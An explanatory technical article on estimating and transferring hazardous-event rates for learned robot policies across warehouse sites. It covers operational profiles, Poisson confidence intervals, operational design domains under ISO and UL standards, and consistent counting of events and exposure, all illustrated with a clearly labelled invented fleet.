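# Transferring measured robot failure rates across sites, tasks and operating conditions

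## What a robot failure rate measures

A robot failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of operation in which they could have occurred. Safety engineers use these rates to judge whether a robot may work near people. The rates matter more when machine learning controls the robot. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that learned components rule out most established ways of gaining assurance, so the case for safety has to rely more on the operating record. Their example is self-driving cars.

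A failure rate comes from particular buildings and tasks, but the people who want to use it are often about to open a different building or give the robot a different job. In November 2026, the logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik set a target of up to 1,000 humanoid robots in warehouses over four years, provided that trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Nobody can run years of trials in every warehouse before the first robot starts work there, so operators will have to estimate failure rates at later sites from results at early ones. How well they can do this depends on what the early rates measured.

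### Learned policies and hazardous events

In robotics, a policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does. Engineers used to write policies by hand, but they train a learned policy from data, often recordings of people steering the robot through the task. Generalist policies take instructions in ordinary language and attempt many tasks. Most are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which convert camera images and an instruction into movements.

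*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes one such policy at work in a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. The team adapted a pretrained VLA model to a single job, picking a transparent bag of accessories out of a pile and tucking it into a cardboard package so that the package closes flat. They recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours in total. They fixed the box and the bin in place and added light panels to keep the scene constant. The policy still fell short of the success rate they wanted. In the two trials that matched production conditions, 65 percent of the failed attempts left some of the bag's contents on top of the product, and in 23 percent the robot grabbed several bags at once.

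Failures like these cost money but need not hurt anyone. Hazardous events are a narrower category, defined as robot behaviours that could injure someone or do damage, such as contact above a force limit. Hitting a rack too hard can count even if nobody is nearby. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes the two because frequent harmless errors make a system unreliable without making it dangerous. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (2022) treats them as the same, on the stated ground that any failure in the applications it considers could end in harm. That simplification is fair for some machines but poor for a robot that packs bags.

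The denominator of the rate is exposure, the amount of operation in which events could occur. Analysts count it in hours, task attempts or encounters with people. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper on a VLA model, uses hours. The robot repeats its task for a fixed time, typically 3,600 seconds, and the testers log an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator stops it. Nomagic, a warehouse robotics company, says that a VLA model running in live warehouses halved the interventions its robots caused (Constantin, 2026, *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*). A count of interventions differs from a count of hazardous events, however. It includes a robot that freezes and waits for help, which endangers no one, and may miss one that clips a passer-by and carries on.

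The choice of exposure also determines which mathematical measure applies. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) distinguish a probability of failure per trial, which suits separate attempts, from a rate of occurrence over continuous exposure such as hours or miles. The hazard rate here is a rate of occurrence, measured in hazardous events per hour of operation.

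### An invented fleet of five warehouses

The following figures are for an invented fleet. One company runs the same learned policy, unchanged, at five warehouses and counts hazardous events the same way at each.

| Site (invented) | Hours | Hazardous events | Events per 1,000 hours | Share of hours with people nearby |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10,000 | 4 | 0.40 | 20% |
| B | 8,000 | 2 | 0.25 | 10% |
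| C | 5,000 | 6 | 1.20 | 80% |
| D | 12,000 | 3 | 0.25 | 10% |
| E | 2,000 | 0 | 0.00 | 20% |
| All five | 37,000 | 15 | 0.41 | 23% |

Of the 15 events, 12 happened with people nearby. A sixth warehouse, site F, is about to open. Its managers expect people nearby 60 percent of the time and want to know what hazard rate to plan for. The obvious candidate is the pooled rate in the bottom row, which is 15 events over 37,000 hours, or 0.41 per 1,000 hours.

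### The rate is an average over conditions

The rate of 0.41 events per 1,000 hours is an average over two conditions with very different rates. The robots in the invented fleet had 12 events in 8,400 hours with people nearby, or 1.43 per 1,000 hours, and 3 events in 28,600 hours without people nearby, or 0.10 per 1,000 hours. The average therefore depends on how these warehouses' hours happened to be split between the two conditions.

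In general, divide a site's operation into conditions that do not overlap and together cover all of it. Let $w_i$ be the share of exposure that falls in condition $i$, and $\lambda_i$ the hazard rate within that condition. The overall rate is then

$$\lambda = \sum_i w_i \lambda_i .$$

The shares $w_i$ make up the site's operational profile, which describes how often each operating condition and task occurs there. For the invented fleet, the sum is 0.227 × 1.43 + 0.773 × 0.10, which returns 0.41. The shares have to use the same unit as the rate. A rate per hour needs shares of hours, and shares of task attempts would give a wrong answer wherever some tasks take longer than others.

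Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues derive the same sum for self-driving cars, weighting the probability of failure in each type of traffic scenario by how often that scenario arises on the road. They contrast these frequencies with the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system's designers intend it to operate safely. The ODD lists the conditions but not how often each occurs.

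A failure rate can therefore change even when the policy does not. Applying the invented fleet's two condition rates gives 0.24 events per 1,000 hours at site B, where people are nearby 10 percent of the time, and 1.16 at site C, where people are nearby 80 percent of the time. The recorded rates were 0.25 and 1.20. They agree partly because the condition rates were calculated from the same 15 events, six of which occurred at site C. Still, the example shows that failure rates at two warehouses can differ nearly fivefold even if the robots are identical.

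*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) measured the same effect in language models. It used two sets of reading questions, BoolQ and RACE-H, and varied the weight on RACE-H from 10 to 90 percent without changing the models. The estimated reliability of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted clearly with the mix, because its accuracy on the two sets differed widely. The estimate for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 stayed fairly stable. The formula predicts both results, since the weights have no effect when every $\lambda_i$ is the same and a larger effect the further apart the condition rates are. In the invented fleet, each additional ten percentage points of time with people nearby adds about 0.13 events per 1,000 hours.

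For the same reason, a list of a policy's known defects is a poor guide to its hazard rate. Zhao gives the example of software faults that each appear about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of them lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, whereas removing one fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2. How often a fault appears depends on the site as well as the program. A defect that makes a policy misjudge distances over shiny floors might appear every week in a warehouse with a polished floor but not for decades in one with matt concrete.

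### Operational profiles and "proven in use"

The idea is older than learned robot policies. John Musa, a software reliability engineer, described the operational profile in *IEEE Software* in 1993. StickyMinds' *more reliable software faster and cheaper* defines it for software as a complete set of a system's operations with their probabilities of occurrence. Its example is a telephone product whose operations include entering a phone number and processing a fax call. Testers who know the profile can try each operation about as often as customers will, and so estimate the failure rate customers will see.

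Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with control equipment that people's safety depends on. The international standard IEC 61508 allows a component with a long record elsewhere to go into a safety system without a fresh assessment if it is "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls for a formal system of failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones, recorded hours in use, a history of firmware revisions, and evidence that the application is "clearly comparable".

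Most of that list is record-keeping, but the last item is a judgement, and the argument depends on it. Graydon (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to a mailing list of system safety engineers, described the whole approach as an argument by analogy that something will work in one situation because it worked in a similar one.

The weighted average shows two ways in which sites may not be comparable. Their shares $w_i$ can differ, as they do for B and C, and reweighting can correct for this if the condition rates have been measured. The rates $\lambda_i$ can also differ. For example, "people nearby" may mean trained staff in marked aisles at one warehouse and visiting lorry drivers at another. Reweighting the old data cannot correct for this difference because those data include no hours with lorry drivers nearby.

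### How much fifteen events can support

Fifteen is a small count, and a second run of 37,000 hours under identical conditions would probably not produce fifteen again. The usual model for this scatter is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events arrive one at a time, independently of each other and at a steady rate. With rate $\lambda$ and exposure $T$, the probability of exactly $n$ events is

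$$P(N=n) = \frac{e^{-\lambda T}(\lambda T)^n}{n!}.$$

The average count is $\lambda T$, and so is the variance. A count that averages 15 therefore has a standard deviation of about four.

The 95 percent interval for the rate is calculated from two expected counts. Fifteen or more events would occur 2.5 percent of the time if the expected number were 8.40, and fifteen or fewer would occur 2.5 percent of the time if it were 24.74. Dividing both figures by 37,000 hours gives an interval of 0.23 to 0.67 events per 1,000 hours around the pooled rate of 0.41. Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses Poisson probabilities directly instead of the bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate for small counts.

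The assumptions that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate may not hold. If a robot strikes the same badly parked pallet three times in one shift, the three events are not independent, and the interval is too narrow. The more serious worry is that the rate may change. In their 2020 study of self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues use the constant-rate model only for an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. For a major software update or a move to another country, they assume two unknown rates, one before the change and one after.

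Site E needs separate treatment because it had no events, and an observed rate of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. At a true rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing no events in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which drops to 5 percent when $\lambda T$ reaches 3.0. The 95 percent upper limit on the rate is therefore about $3/T$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations without a complication. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it as 3/n for more than 30 patients. The rule was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

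For site E in the invented fleet, the limit is 3 events per 2,000 hours, or 1.5 per 1,000, which is higher than the rate at site C, the worst of the five. At the fleet's pooled rate, a site would record no events in 2,000 hours about 44 percent of the time, so E's zero events are very weak evidence that it is safer than the others.

### What the interval leaves out

The interval from 0.23 to 0.67 estimates the average failure rate over those 37,000 hours, with whatever mix of sites and people they contained. It is valid for that average because when counts from several sites each follow a Poisson distribution, their total does too, even if the sites have different rates. But it doesn't account for differences between sites, so site F's managers can't treat it as the range in which their own rate will fall. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would narrow the interval to roughly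 0.34 to 0.48, even if site C's rate stayed at three times the average.

The invented fleet already shows signs of such differences. At the pooled rate, the expected count at site C was two events, but it had six. A Poisson count with a mean of two reaches six or more slightly less than 2 percent of the time, although that figure overstates the evidence because site C was singled out after the fact as the worst of five sites.

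Site F will be busier with people than any of the five sites except C, and the weighted average puts its rate at about 0.90 per 1,000 hours, above the top of the interval. That figure corrects only for how busy each site is with people, the one difference anyone recorded. Warehouses also differ in lighting, floor surfaces, stock and staff habits, so the range for a new site has to allow for variation in rates caused by unrecorded differences. Partial pooling, which calculates each site's rate from its own data and the other sites' together, can estimate that variation, but with five sites and 15 events the estimate will be rough.

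## Writing down the operating conditions that the evidence covers

To correct the invented fleet's hazard rate for lighting or floor surfaces, as well as for people nearby, site F's managers would need a record of those conditions at the old sites and the new one. Makers of self-driving vehicles already list such conditions in a standard format when they write an operational design domain (ODD).

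### The ODD in road-vehicle standards

The British standards body BSI (2020) published PAS 1883, which it called the first taxonomy for specifying the ODD of an automated driving system. PAS 1883 contributed to an international standard, ISO 34503, and BSI (2025) has since turned it into a guide to applying that standard.

The international version, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery elements stay in one place, like roads and junctions. Environmental conditions include weather, light and network connectivity. Dynamic elements are things that move, including the vehicle itself. Whoever writes the ODD must supply an objective measurement for every attribute. The standard's example for "light rain" is less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Limits can also depend on one another, as when a vehicle may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h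 in rain. Naming a broad attribute includes everything beneath it, so an ODD that permits "rainfall" without qualification permits rain of any intensity.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, puts this into mathematics. Suppose that $n$ attributes describe a vehicle's surroundings and that attribute $A_i$ takes its values from a set $D_i$. The operational domain (OD) is every possible combination of values,

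$$OD = D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n .$$

An ODD specification is a list of statements $S_1, \dots, S_m$, each of which compares an attribute with a value. The ODD is the part of the operational domain where all of them are true:

$$ODD = \{x \in OD : S_1(x) \wedge S_2(x) \wedge \dots \wedge S_m(x)\}.$$

Shakeri's example is a vehicle that may drive only on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. If we ignore speed and consider only motorways, regional roads and rural roads, each with or without a pedestrian, the operational domain has six elements. The operational design domain (ODD) contains one of them, a motorway without a pedestrian.

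Shakeri argues that the attribute lists ISO and others call an "ODD taxonomy" really describe the operational domain. The distinction matters in practice for a fleet because, if every warehouse uses the same list, their records stay comparable even after engineers widen or narrow the permitted ranges.

The writer of an ODD also has to decide how to treat attributes it doesn't mention. Shakeri makes the permissive assumption that they may take any value. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) explains that ASAM OpenODD, a format from the car industry, also offers a restrictive mode, in which anything unlisted is outside the ODD. Restrictive is the better default when an ODD describes the conditions that failure evidence covers. If nobody thought to list temperature, a permissive ODD would allow the robot into a cold store, where it has never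 worked. Taken literally, the restrictive mode would forbid every temperature, so the operator needs a working rule, such as keeping unlisted attributes within the range found at existing sites until somebody has checked.

A robot can still encounter conditions that its developer has excluded. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products (UL, 2023), therefore requires developers to argue that an exclusion creates no unacceptable risk. One of its examples is an operational design domain (ODD) that excludes snow. Snow can still fall unexpectedly during a journey, so the developer has to show that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane and that snow is rare enough at that location for the occasional stopped vehicle to be an acceptable risk.

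### What a robot's ODD has to add

UL 4600 leaves out a product's "specific intended function", giving surface cleaning and fragile deliveries as examples. That omission is tolerable for a car, whose function is mostly to drive, but a robot that lifts, packs or pours can injure someone through the job itself.

Felske and colleagues similarly argue that driving farm machinery is only a means to doing the work, and that the work changes the field. They therefore add a "process" category to the ODD, whose variables each have a starting value, a trigger and an end value. For instance, crop height drops from 70 centimetres to 20 when a cutter bar passes. Indoor robots change their surroundings too. The pile of accessory bags in front of the Siemens packing robot shrinks with every pick, so an ODD that described only a full bin would not cover the end of every batch.

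In their cultivation example, which they made up to illustrate the method, the ODD shrinks as they compare it with imagined scenes. It begins with a tractor that tills any stubble field in Europe, day or night, as long as it is dry. A scene in the Austrian foothills leads them to limit slopes to 10 percent, and a snow-covered field leads them to exclude snow and frozen soil. They then narrow the region from Europe to Germany, because collecting data on every European condition would be too complex. This last change fits the ODD to the evidence they could hope to gather, which is good practice for anyone who intends to rely on a measured rate.

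They also exclude people 2 metres tall or more, because the imagined detection software might misclassify them as trees. This exclusion is less convincing, since a tall farmhand can still walk into the field. Under UL's rule, the developer would need a way to keep such people out, or evidence that the tractor stops for them.

Relevant conditions include more than the robot's surroundings. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) lists five kinds of change that a home robot has to cope with: in its environment, its own state and history, its commands, the behaviour of its components, and the physical dynamics. In the paper's hypothetical example, a robot carries a hot drink. A chair in its path is a change of environment, but a new task that arrives while the robot still holds the drink is a change of state, which a description of the room would not include.

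If a generalist policy accepts commands in ordinary language, the ODD needs a separate entry for them. The SafeGate system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) analyses each command for hazards on its own, then in the particular scene, and also for the particular user, including their age group and mobility limits. "Bring the soup to the table" might be acceptable in a home with two adults but not in one with a toddler. The ODD therefore has to record commands together with the people present.

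The network connection is an operating condition for any robot that relies on remote help. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) treats the connection as one component of the ODD of a remotely operated vehicle, and the same would apply to a warehouse robot that calls a remote operator when it gets stuck. Camera placement also belongs on the list because a learned policy acts on images, and a knock that shifts a camera by a centimetre changes every image the policy receives.

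ISO 34503 excludes the role of the driver or dispatcher from the ODD, and covers the vehicle's internal condition in an annex under a wider term, "operational design conditions". That boundary is of little use for transferring evidence, because a worn gripper or an absent attendant may change the hazard rate as much as a dark aisle does. Both should go on the list of operating conditions.

A list like this could grow indefinitely. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a way to build one for an automated parking system. Engineers draw a graph of the abilities the system needs and note which outside conditions each ability depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for example, depends partly on light levels and the angle of the sun. For a warehouse robot, the same method would link judging distance to floor reflections, and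 holding a tote to the tote's weight and gripper wear. The method gives a reason for considering each condition, but only experiments can show which conditions matter much.

### Limits of use in robot standards and machinery law

Industrial robot standards split the description of operating conditions between two parties. ISO's *Robotics*, the first part of ISO 10218:2025, treats the robot, an arm without a gripper, workpiece or task, as an incomplete machine. A "robot application" includes all of these, and a "robot cell" also includes the safeguarded space and any obstacle that affects the risk assessment. The second part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the design and integration of applications and cells. The manufacturer can therefore state the robot's own limits, but much of the ODD depends on facts that only the integrator or the site has.

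The first part also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be verified as collaborative. Hazard rates likewise depend on the application, so nobody should expect an arm that packs foam to have the same rate as an arm of the same model that packs knives.

The definition of an industrial environment includes warehouses, and an industrial robot may sit on a mobile platform, but both parts of ISO 10218 exclude hazards from the platform's movement. They also exclude consumer robots and service robots to which the public has access. Other ISO standards cover some of these exclusions, including ISO 3691-4 on driverless industrial trucks and ISO 13482 on personal care robots. The maker of a mobile robot with an arm therefore has to use several documents to work out the robot's limits of use.

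*Essential health and safety requirements*, an annex to the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, requires manufacturers to determine the limits of the machinery, including its intended use and "any reasonably foreseeable misuse". *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, summarises the Regulation as requiring machinery to meet the safety requirements when people use it as intended or in reasonably foreseeable conditions. This covers more than an ODD, which describes only the conditions the designers chose. It may cover much more for a robot that takes spoken instructions, since anyone within earshot can give it a job that nobody planned.

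The Regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, say that the risk assessment should address software updates the manufacturer foresees and risks from an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. Someone who later makes an unplanned physical or digital change to a machine may have to carry out a new conformity assessment if the change creates a hazard that requires significant new protection. A new instruction changes neither the hardware nor the software, so this provision probably does not cover it. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) lists reusing robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits as a difficulty. A user can do this to a robot running a generalist policy with a one-sentence instruction, so the statement of intended use should specify which instructions the robot will accept.

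Home robots are a harder case because the recitals exclude household appliances for domestic use, which other product laws cover, but do not specify whether a general-purpose humanoid counts as one.

### An ODD for the invented fleet

The table below gives a short ODD for the invented fleet. The last column shows the conditions in which the robots at sites A to E have worked. The limits and records are also invented, and none is a recommendation.

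| Attribute | Permitted (invented) | Test | Recorded at sites A to E (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and instruction | Move totes between rack and conveyor, on 12 fixed commands | Software rejects any other command | 9 of the 12 commands |
| Objects and payload | Closed plastic totes up to 15 kg | Wrist load sensor and tote barcode | Up to 11 kg |
| People | Up to three within 3 m, all with training badges, none faster than 2 m/s | Laser scanner and badge reader | Up to three, all with badges |
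| Layout | Aisles with at least 1.8 m clear width | Weekly laser survey | 2.0 m or wider |
| Lighting and reflections | 200 to 1,000 lux at the rack, no foil packaging | Light meter each shift, stock list | 250 to 800 lux, no foil |
| Floor | Slope under 2%, gloss up to 40 units, no standing water | Level and gloss meter monthly, hourly inspection | Gloss 5 to 15 units, level and dry |
| Camera placement | Within 5 mm and 1° of the drawing | Calibration target at start of shift | Within 3 mm and 1° |
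| Robot wear | Gripper pads with under 500 hours of use | Maintenance counter | Up to 480 hours |
| Network | Delay under 100 ms for 99% of messages each minute | Network log | Within the limit |
| Supervision | One attendant on the floor for every eight robots or fewer | Shift roster and badge log | One for every five or fewer |

Suppose the first draft of the entry for people had read "Staff may work near the robot". This wording doesn't specify how near they may come, how many may be there, or whether a visiting lorry driver is staff, so two supervisors could watch the same hour of video and disagree about whether the robot was inside its ODD. The revised entry replaces "near" with 3 metres and "staff" with anyone wearing a training badge, and adds limits on speed and the number of people. A scanner and a badge reader can check all of this, so two supervisors with the same logs should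 reach the same answer. The 3-metre distance can also define "people nearby" in the fleet's exposure records.

### Permitted, covered and actual conditions

The last column of the table lists the covered conditions, those where the fleet has gathered failure evidence. They are narrower than the ODD. Suppose site F has a polished floor with a gloss of 30 units. The ODD permits it, but all of the fleet's 37,000 hours were on floors with a gloss of 15 or less. The engineers intended the robots to work on such a floor, but the measured failure rate is not evidence of how they will perform there.

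Engineers can also derive an ODD from recorded data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) does so by estimating a region around sampled operating points. Such a region shows the conditions in which a system has operated, so for the invented fleet it would include the conditions of all 15 hazardous events. Engineers also need to record the hours spent in each condition, because ten minutes in a narrow aisle provides much less evidence than a thousand hours.

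The conditions that actually occur at a site are also a separate matter. For the cameras and other sensors of self-driving cars, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) similarly distinguishes the ODD that people describe in words, the true distribution of conditions where the car will drive, and the sample available to developers. ISO 34503 uses the term "target operational domain" for the place of deployment, but defines it as a set of conditions, without the frequencies that an operational profile would include.

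A set of permitted conditions is not enough to determine the overall rate, which is an average of the condition rates weighted by the share of operating hours spent in each condition. Without those shares, the overall rate could be anywhere between the lowest and highest condition rates. For example, if an ODD says only that people may be nearby, site F's rate could be anywhere from 0.10 to 1.43 events per 1,000 hours, even if both condition rates were exact and carried over to the new site.

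Even a rough profile narrows this range a great deal. If site F's managers are confident that people will be nearby between 50 and 70 percent of the time, the range shrinks to between 0.77 and 1.03. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for the perception systems of self-driving cars, uses such upper and lower bounds on how often each condition occurs. It suggests taking them from outside records such as weather data and vehicle sales, and warns that they may vary with geography. For a warehouse that has not opened yet, managers could use shift rotas and delivery schedules. Once it is running, they can calculate the frequencies as *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) does, by counting how often each condition occurs and dividing by the total.

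The profile has to include conditions that the ODD excludes. Suppose that visiting lorry drivers, who have no training badges, account for a quarter of site F's hours with people nearby, or 15 percent of all its hours. The covered conditions contribute 0.68 events per 1,000 hours to the site's rate, and the hours with drivers contribute 0.15 times a rate that nobody has measured. If robots are as safe around drivers as around staff, the total is the 0.90 calculated earlier. If they are three times as dangerous around drivers, the total is 1.33. Writing "trained staff only" in the ODD would not by itself change the rate. The managers could put up a barrier, have the robot stop when it detects someone without a badge, or run tests with drivers present to measure the missing rate.

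It is also not enough to know the share of each condition separately. If people are nearby 60 percent of the time and the light is dim 20 percent of the time, the two could coincide for anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of the site's hours. That overlap matters if the robot has particular trouble seeing people in dim light. But recording every combination soon becomes impossible. Ten attributes with three levels each make 59,049 combinations, and the invented fleet's 37,000 hours would give each one about 38 minutes even if they were spread evenly. Site F's managers can check all ten attributes against their limits, but they can estimate a joint profile for only a few. They should choose the ones that change the hazard rate most.

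## Counting hazardous events and exposure the same way at every site

The five warehouses in the invented fleet count hazardous events the same way, but real warehouses often won't. If one logs every contact with a rack and another logs only contact that causes damage, their rates will differ even if their robots behave identically.

### Defining a hazardous event

The severity threshold can reverse a comparison between sites. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (George Mason University, 2025) reports that robotic fulfilment centres had 40 percent fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77 percent more non-severe injuries. These figures are for injuries to workers, not robot errors. The robotic centres look safer if a manager counts only severe injuries, but may well not if the manager counts every injury.

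*Learning to Assist* (2026), a paper on robots that help people with assembly, distinguishes failures, which require someone to reset the robot, from mistakes, which don't. Neither category measures how dangerous an event was. The paper also counts handover collisions, in which the robot touches an outstretched hand, though none injured anyone. The definition includes both light touches and hard blows, but if each record includes the measured force, analysts can apply a different threshold later.

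A definition also needs a rule for when one event ends and the next begins. For the invented fleet, a hazardous event could be any contact above 100 newtons or any dropped tote, with repeated contacts within ten seconds counted once. (Those limits are invented too.)

### Collisions in language-guided navigation

Pham, Luong and Le (2026) show in *Successful but Unsafe* how much such rules matter. They ran six published navigation agents, which follow written directions through simulated buildings, on 1,839 routes. An agent succeeded if it stopped within 3 metres of its goal. The simulator flagged a collision whenever it cut a forward step short to keep the agent in the walkable area.

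Simulators commonly let an agent slide along an obstacle after hitting it. Under that rule, 38.5 to 56.8 percent of successful runs included at least one collision, depending on the agent. When the researchers reran the same routes with contact blocking the agent's motion, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav had the highest success rate with sliding, 67.5 percent, but fell to 31.4 percent and third place without it. Of the surveyed papers that report standard results, only three state which rule they used.

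The ranking also depends on what counts as one collision. With sliding off, the agent CMA averaged 300 collision steps per run and the agent StreamVLN averaged 202. If an unbroken series of collision steps counts as one event, CMA had 3.6 events per run and StreamVLN had 46.8. CMA tended to keep pushing against the same obstacle. For a warehouse, events are probably the better count, as long as the record also includes how long each contact lasted. The simulated collisions have no force, so neither count shows how many would have hurt someone.

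### Choosing a unit of exposure

The choice of denominator, such as hours, attempts or completed tasks, matters just as much. *Habilis-β* compares its model with another VLA model, π0.5, in one-hour runs on a humanoid robot doing logistics work. Habilis-β averaged 137.4 seconds between interventions and π0.5 averaged 46.1, so π0.5 needed about three times as many interventions per hour. But Habilis-β completed 124 tasks in the hour, against 19 for π0.5. π0.5 needed about 4.6 times as many interventions per attempt and about 19 times as many per completed task.

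Hours are a suitable measure of exposure for hazards that can arise whenever the robot is running. Attempts suit hazards tied to the task, such as dropping a load, and encounters suit collisions with people. One worker who stands beside the conveyor for an hour counts as one encounter, while sixty workers who each walk past for a minute count as sixty. Recording all three measures is worthwhile because converting a rate per hour into a rate per encounter requires the number of encounters.

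Sites that measure exposure in hours need the same rule for which hours count. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), the session clock pauses while a person helps the robot, and the researchers log the person's time separately. The robot spent about a quarter of the remaining time on detection and on returning its arm to the starting position. A site that left this time out of its exposure would report a rate about a third higher than a site that included it, for the same events.

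Exposure time should also include time the robot spends standing still. In *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), AI models steered a simulated robot through city streets. The robot had 3.31 collisions per run when the simulation paused for the model to choose its next move, and 40.68 when the simulation kept running, although it still reached its destination about as often (94.1 percent of runs, against 91.3). About 84 percent of the collisions in the running version happened while the model was still deciding. The models' instructions also differed between the two versions, so the pause may not explain the whole increase. For a warehouse, the event definition should specify whether someone walking into a stationary robot counts.

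### Interventions and stopped runs

Operators often step in before anything has gone irreversibly wrong. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on training robots with human corrections, points out that some of these attempts would have succeeded anyway, so counting every intervention as a failure inflates the failure rate. *Mulligan* therefore tests policies in separate runs, where an operator's early stop counts as a failure only if the operator records that the robot could not have recovered.

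Ignoring interventions causes the opposite error. If an attendant presses the emergency stop just before a robot hits a colleague, no hazardous event occurs, so the hazard rate describes the robot and the attendant together. The invented fleet had at least one attendant for every five robots. If site F has one for every eight, as the ODD permits, its attendants may prevent fewer collisions, and its hazard rate may be higher even with the same policy.

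The log should therefore distinguish interventions that probably prevented a hazardous event from those that didn't. This is hard to judge. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) notes that a safe outcome after a self-driving car brakes does not prove that it needed to brake. Analysts have to use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on how they model the movements of other road users. Given this uncertainty, an operator could report the hazard rate both with and without the events that attendants probably prevented.

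*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends deciding before a test what help is permitted and how to count it, at least when the result is meant to show how much responsibility a robot can take on. The same practice would stop a warehouse from explaining away inconvenient interventions afterwards. If a run is stopped, the hours up to the stop should still count as exposure, because dropping stopped runs would remove many runs in which something was going wrong.

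### How sites find events

A sensor can detect an event that nobody sees, but only if the event changes what the sensor measures. Some navigation software infers a collision when a robot is commanded to move forward and stays where it is. Pham and colleagues tested this method in a simulator that let robots slide along obstacles, and found that it missed 78 to 88 percent of the runs in which the simulator had flagged contact. For one agent, the method detected collisions in 6.4 percent of successful runs, while the simulator flagged them in 41.7 percent. A warehouse that detected collisions only from stalled wheels would also miss glancing blows.

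Video review can catch those, but watching thousands of hours of footage takes a lot of staff time. AI models could do some of the work, though there is little evidence to support relying on them alone. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which a language model missed nearly 83 percent of unsafe robot trajectories, either calling them safe or identifying the wrong step. Newer models may do better. In *Mulligan*, a Gemini model labelled how far each attempt had progressed. It agreed exactly with a human reviewer on 12 of 19 audited attempts and was within one stage on 18. That is good enough to choose clips for people to watch, but danger is probably harder to judge than progress.

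Staff reports cost the least to collect but are the most likely to vary between sites, because they depend on someone noticing the event and being willing to report it.

### When one site reports half its events

Suppose sites A and E in the invented fleet each run for another 40,000 hours at the same true rate, 0.40 events per 1,000 hours. Each site has 16 events, but staff at E report only 8. An auditor then checks a random quarter of the hours at both sites, using force readings and video instead of staff reports.

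| | Site A (invented) | Site E (invented) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hours | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| True events | 16 | 16 |
| Events staff reported | 16 | 8 |
| Reported rate per 1,000 hours | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Hours audited | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Events the auditor found | 4 | 4 |
| Of these, events staff had reported | 4 | 2 |
| Estimated share reported | 100% | 50% |
| Corrected rate per 1,000 hours | 0.40 | 0.40 |

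Before the audit, site E looks twice as safe as site A, and collecting more data would make this mistake more convincing. After 400,000 hours at each site, the reported counts would be about 160 events at site A and 80 at site E, a difference that chance could hardly explain.

Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, explain why the reports alone cannot reveal the problem. If events follow a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda T$ and staff report each one independently with probability $\pi$, the reported count $Z$ also follows a Poisson distribution:

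$$Z \sim \text{Poisson}(\pi\lambda T).$$

The reported count depends only on the product $\pi\lambda$, so a low hazard rate with full reporting can look the same as a high hazard rate with poor reporting. Telling them apart requires outside information about $\pi$. The researchers applied the model to tuberculosis in Brazil, where separate studies had estimated that the authorities detected 84 to 91 percent of cases. An audit can provide the same kind of information for a warehouse. Dividing site E's reported rate of 0.20 by its estimated reporting share of 0.5 gives the correct rate of 0.40.

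The example assumes that the audit found exactly the expected number of events. Two missed events in 10,000 hours are consistent with a missed-event rate anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72 per 1,000 hours. Adding the reported 0.20 gives a total between 0.22 and 0.92, before allowing for chance in the reported count. Checking all 40,000 hours would narrow the range for missed events to between 0.09 and 0.39, if the auditor found eight. For events this rare, it makes sense for someone to check every force spike. Auditors could also estimate the reporting share from minor contacts, which are more common, but staff may be less likely to report a minor contact than a serious one.

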